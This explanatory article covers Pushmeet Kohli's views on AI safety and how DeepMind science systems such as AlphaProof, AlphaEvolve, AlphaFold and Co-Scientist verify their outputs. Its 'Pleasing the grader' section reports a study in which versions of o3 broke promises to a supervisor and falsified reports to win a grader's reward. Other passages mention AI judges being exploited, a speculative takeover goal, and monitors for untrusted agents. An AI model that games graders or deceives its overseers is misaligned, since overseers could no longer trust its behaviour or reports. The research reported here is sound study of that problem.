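Kohli told Wiblin that near-term and long-term safety research have much the same underlying problems. Researchers who work on today's systems talk about consistency with a specification, while those who study future systems talk about aligning an AI's values with people's. In his view, both are trying to make a system do what people intend.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives this some support. It argues that even the most advanced systems remain vulnerable to adversarial attack, which is a serious problem for proposals to align future ones. For example, if a developer uses one AI to judge another's work, the AI being judged may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

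Kohli did see one problem specific to general systems. A limited language is enough to specify a narrow task, for example by setting a bound on how far each pixel can change, but instructing an AGI would require a language in which people could ask for anything. Human language is the obvious candidate, but a very different intelligence might have concepts of its own. People would then have to build a translator or design the system to share their concepts.

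Large language models have since made it normal to give a computer instructions in plain English, which removes part of the difficulty Kohli described. But a model that can repeat an instruction correctly may still not follow it.

### Pleasing the grader

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether this teaches a model to do what people want or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers needed a way to tell them apart.

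Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, and never showed a model acting on this information, so the copies had no example to imitate.

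Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking case, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, worked out that the grader would only run tests on the code, and broke the promise anyway.

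Højmark and colleagues also used habits with no moral weight, such as whether a program puts text in single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The grader's influence grew during training, while contests without the grader changed much less, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. But the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main tests, and all the evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

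Separate models that had learned to cheat on coding tests showed a similar effect. In a test of one coding habit, the grader's preference shifted the behaviour of the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

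Kohli's account explains part of this. A grader is a partial specification, and training produced a system that satisfied the grader in ways the developers did not intend. A better grader would probably help, since the late version mostly kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty.

But the late version could also state what the leadership wanted, so poor communication does not explain its failure. Further training had made it follow the grader more closely. The usual remedy for a gap in the examples is to add more varied ones. Højmark and colleagues explain that this may not work here because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as one that shares the developers' aims, so training does not penalise the guessing.

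Shah gave Wiblin and Harris a more general form of this argument in 2023. Rewards affect a network only through the adjustments they cause during training. If two reward functions cause the same adjustments on the same experience, they produce the same network. So even a correct reward function does not determine which goal the network learns. In a well-known case that Højmark and colleagues mention, developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Both behaviors earn the same reward if the coin is always at the right-hand end.

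A proof of the kind Kohli's team worked on would avoid this difficulty, because it covers a system's behaviour on every permitted input, whatever the reason for that behaviour. But nobody has formally defined a broken promise or built a verifier that can handle a model of this size. The study supports Kohli's view of where the problem starts, and counts against the idea that stronger optimisation will fix it. It also weakens the argument that safety is in a company's own interest, because a model that pleases graders will do well on the tests the company uses to decide whether to release it.

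Shah had made a similar prediction seven months earlier, telling 80,000 Hours that reinforcement learning on tasks lasting up to a week or a month would probably teach a model to grab whatever earns a high score in that time. He also considers it plausible that a model would develop an ambitious long-term goal, such as taking over the world, but sees no compelling reason to expect this by default.

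He agrees with Kohli on much of this. In the excerpts from Wiblin, he says that the alignment research he favours looks "very, very, very similar" to capabilities research, and he expects many problems to show up early enough for researchers to work on them. But he puts little weight on the good behaviour of current models. His original worry was how people would oversee a system whose arguments they could no longer follow, and in late 2025 he thought AI had not yet reached that point. Kohli says that two problems can have the same abstract description, but they can still differ in whether anyone can check the answer.

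Shah plans for the possibility that training fails. He wants DeepMind to treat its AI agents somewhat like employees it does not trust. Each agent would have its own identity on the company's systems and would have to justify every permission it requests. A monitor would read the agent's reasoning and pass anything suspicious to a person. He expects that, in the medium term, DeepMind will probably rely on such controls when it argues that Gemini, its main language model, is safe to use inside the company.

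## How the science systems Kohli oversees check their answers

The science systems Kohli oversees also allow for the possibility that a model is wrong. These later systems mostly check each answer a model gives, whereas the robustness team tried to prove properties of the network itself. In the 2025 podcast interview *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, from Sequoia Capital, Kohli describes a language model coupled to a "harness". It consists of an evaluator, which scores the model's proposals, and a search procedure, which uses the scores to choose what to try next.

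His early example is FunSearch, a DeepMind system in which a language model wrote short functions for open mathematical problems. Language models often hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. Kohli says hallucinations were welcome in FunSearch because a few of them were new ideas, and the system's evaluator could pick those out. With an evaluator like that, a model can be wrong nearly all the time and still be useful. The quality of the results depends heavily on the evaluator, and Kohli recommends the approach only for problems where people trust theirs.

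### AlphaProof: Lean accepts or rejects

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem and proves it with short commands called tactics. For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", the user can apply one tactic to assume "P and Q" and another to split the goal into proving Q and proving P. Both then follow from the assumption. Lean assembles these steps into a complete proof, and its core program, the kernel, checks that it follows the rules of logic.

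AlphaProof learned to write such proofs by reinforcement learning, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Kohli is one of the paper's 39 authors. The researchers first trained a network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The next stage needed far more problems than people had ever put into Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language, often in several ways, into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then repeated a cycle:

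1. A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove it or disprove it.
2. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a search program follows the most promising lines.
3. Lean runs each tactic and rejects any that is invalid.
4. If the search completes a proof or a disproof, the network trains on its steps. Failed attempts don't affect the network.

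AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal in two, only the longer branch counts, so AlphaProof loses five points instead of eight for branches of three and five steps. This encourages it to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

Many of the 80 million translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. The researchers checked each finished proof again with the ordinary version of Lean and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. This mattered because the search uses temporary placeholders for unfinished parts of a proof.

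In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. The researchers froze the system before the problems came out, and experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Their first attempts at one combinatorics problem failed for a whole day. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth, the hardest in the contest.

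AlphaProof proved three of the five problems, including Problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. It spent two to three days on each one, practising on variations of the problem, which is far longer than contestants get. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

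When AlphaProof fails, it runs out of time without a proof, so like the dual method for networks, it is sound but incomplete. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people intended. Before the Olympiad, Gemini correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, but only a third of those in combinatorics. People make mistakes too, and Hubert and colleagues had to correct a public benchmark in which some problems contained contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of such a problem even though the proof established nothing of interest. Subtraction can also cause errors because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0 and a familiar rule such as (a − b) + b = a does not always hold.

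A mathematician can run a Lean proof without trusting the model that wrote it or the company behind the model. To know what Lean has confirmed, the mathematician then has to read only the definitions and the final statement.

### AlphaEvolve: a score that somebody has to write

Most problems don't come with a Lean statement, but a program can still score solutions to many of them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), which Kohli co-authored, describes a system of the same name that uses such scores to improve computer programs.

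The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that runs any version and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then takes an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt for Gemini, along with other past attempts and their scores. Gemini returns changes to particular lines. AlphaEvolve makes the changes, runs the new program, and stores it with its score. Programs that score well become the starting points for later rounds. A small, fast version of Gemini supplies most of the ideas, and a larger one occasionally adds better ones. To save computing time, a new program may have to pass easy tests before AlphaEvolve runs the hard ones.

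The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers needs 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice brings the 4 × 4 case down to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. Such methods are easy for the evaluator to check, because a computer can confirm that a method gives the right product and count its multiplications. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found better ways to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. Schrödinger, a company that makes chemistry software, used it to make one kind of molecular model about four times faster, according to Google DeepMind (2026).

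A good evaluator can make even a weak model useful. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. For one of the simpler problems, the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. But for a harder problem, the small model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

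They also found that the choice of evaluator strongly affects the results. One of their examples shows how a score can go wrong. The task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The best possible network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines. Suppose the evaluator gives one point for each line and takes off 0.1 for each forbidden loop. Adding any further line to the best network creates one triangle and six loops of four, so the score becomes

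175 + 1 − 7 × 0.1 = 175.3

and the search prefers a network that breaks the rules. A larger penalty would fix this. The evaluator could also reject every illegal network outright, but then a network with one bad loop would score no better than one with a thousand, and the search would get no credit for coming closer. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises smoothly as solutions improve, and sometimes struggles when it does not.

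A score also covers only the cases tested. In one experiment, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would solve a problem for every size *n*, and scored the program on a range of sizes. AlphaEvolve found a general pattern for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, then proved that the pattern always works. AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, which confirmed the pattern for the cases nobody had tested.

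Users often don't realize what they forgot to specify until they see the first results. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to prepare a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

In his 2026 *Daedalus* essay, *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli writes that AI agents tend to find solutions that violate assumptions the scientists made but left out of the problem description. He calls this "a specification problem". Seven years earlier, he had told Wiblin that "you can only verify what you can specify". The problem is more pressing with the newer systems, because a stronger search is more likely to find any loophole in the specification.

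Being able to read a solution should help people notice a loophole. Kohli says AlphaEvolve is not a black box because it writes its solutions as readable programs. This is true of some uses, such as a scheduling rule that Google's engineers value being able to debug. But for most of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution, and Georgiev and colleagues say these programs are not easy to interpret. Mathematicians can still study the object a program finds, and in one case this led to a new paper.

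### AlphaFold: estimating its own error

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. No program can determine by logic whether a predicted shape is right, and measuring the real shape can take years. AlphaFold therefore gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how closely that part of the structure would agree with a laboratory measurement.

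The agreement score uses the distances from one amino acid to its neighbours within 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It is the average of the shares of those distances that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If the four shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the score is 82.5. The network can learn to predict this score during training because the real structure is available. For a new protein, only the predicted score is available.

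The score tracks real error fairly well. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), by Jumper, Evans and colleagues, compared predicted and actual agreement for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. The predictions were about right on average but well off for some proteins. Scores above 90 indicate high accuracy, while scores below 50 often mean the region has no fixed shape on its own.

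A high score can still mislead because it describes only the local structure. Two rigid parts of a protein can both score above 90 even if the angle between them is wrong, so AlphaFold reports a separate estimate of error in their relative positions. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with experimental data and found that even some predictions with very high confidence did not fit. The same network produces both the structure and the score, so both can be wrong for an unusual protein.

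Kohli thinks AlphaFold's confidence score is a large part of why biologists use it. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, he imagines a version that is right 99% of the time but gives no warning when it is wrong. (He puts AlphaFold's actual accuracy at perhaps 90 or 95%.) He says a researcher who spent two years on one of the wrong predictions would tell others not to use it. He adds that today's language models lack calibrated uncertainty, meaning confidence that matches how often they are right.

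He also recalls a biologist who had collected laboratory data on one protein for ten years without working out its structure. AlphaFold 2 produced a structure that fitted the data. This match is stronger evidence that the structure is right than a confidence score would be, because the data came from outside the network.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. It generates structures by diffusion, a method that many image generators use, starting with the atoms in random positions and moving them step by step towards a plausible arrangement. When part of a protein has no fixed shape, the model still has to place the atoms there, and it may arrange them in a neat fold that does not exist.

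AlphaFold 3 can invent folds in regions that have no fixed shape, which the paper by Abramson, Adler and colleagues calls hallucination. To reduce it, they added predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data. The earlier version drew shapeless regions as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. They also had to change how the model learned its confidence scores. Diffusion training covers one step at a time and produces no finished structure to score, so they ran a quick, coarse version of the whole process during training. Invented folds usually get low confidence scores, so researchers can usually spot them by checking the scores as well as the picture.

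### Co-Scientist: experts and laboratories

There may be no proof, score or database of known answers for checking a new explanation of a disease. AI Co-Scientist, which Google launched in 2025, uses several copies of Gemini to propose, criticise, rank and revise hypotheses. Kohli says that its first answer may be little better than ordinary Gemini's, but that its answers improve greatly over days of computing. He suggests that Gemini is better at recognising good ideas than at coming up with them. That would explain the improvement, but the same model proposes and judges the hypotheses and may miss its own mistakes, so a high ranking is weak evidence that a hypothesis is true.

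Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives two encouraging cases. In one, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, and its top-ranked one matched the team's conclusion that genetic material moves between bacterial species by acquiring tails from viruses. However, *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had described these borrowed tails. Co-Scientist still had to take the last step, but it started much closer to the answer than a comparison of two days with most of a decade suggests.

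In the other case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his had any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked scarring and helped the cells regenerate. This is better evidence, because nobody knew the results beforehand. But the comparison covered only five drugs, and a drug that works on cells in a laboratory may not work in a patient.

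Both cases needed an expert who could judge the suggestions. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, says that one hallucinated claim on page ten can invalidate a whole report. He would like such systems to indicate when their answers are uncertain, as AlphaFold does, but nobody has solved that for open-ended scientific reasoning. Making the system more cautious may not be enough, since it could then suggest more ideas that scientists already have. SynthID, a watermark from Kohli's unit, helps people identify AI-generated content but doesn't verify whether a claim is true.

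Aletheia, a DeepMind system for research mathematics, falls between these cases and AlphaProof. One model writes proofs in ordinary language, and a second looks for flaws and sends flawed proofs back. In February 2026 it solved six of the ten unpublished problems in a challenge called First Proof. Thang Luong, who led the work, warns of "proof indigestion" if AI produces results faster than people can review them. He wants to combine Lean's certainty with checkers that can read ordinary mathematical writing.

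Outside mathematics, the tests are often physical. GNoME, a DeepMind system for finding new materials, predicted 380,000 stable ones, but Kohli notes that laboratories still have to make and test the most promising. GNoME's predictions rest on an approximation of quantum chemistry. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that if scientists trusted a computer model completely, they could stop once a solution passed the model's checks, but otherwise they have to test the result in the real world.

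In Lubroth's *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence* (2026), Kohli predicts that the pace of science will depend on how quickly people can specify problems and validate results, while AI does more of the work in between. He expects people to keep choosing the problems for the foreseeable future, because an AI that chose them would need a model of society as a whole, which he says is not currently possible.

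DeepMind has a biology laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and is building an automated one for materials. Kohli says they are for validation, though the results could also help train the models if experiments became efficient enough. Automation will speed up some of this work, but DeepMind says that the laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that cells still take time to grow.
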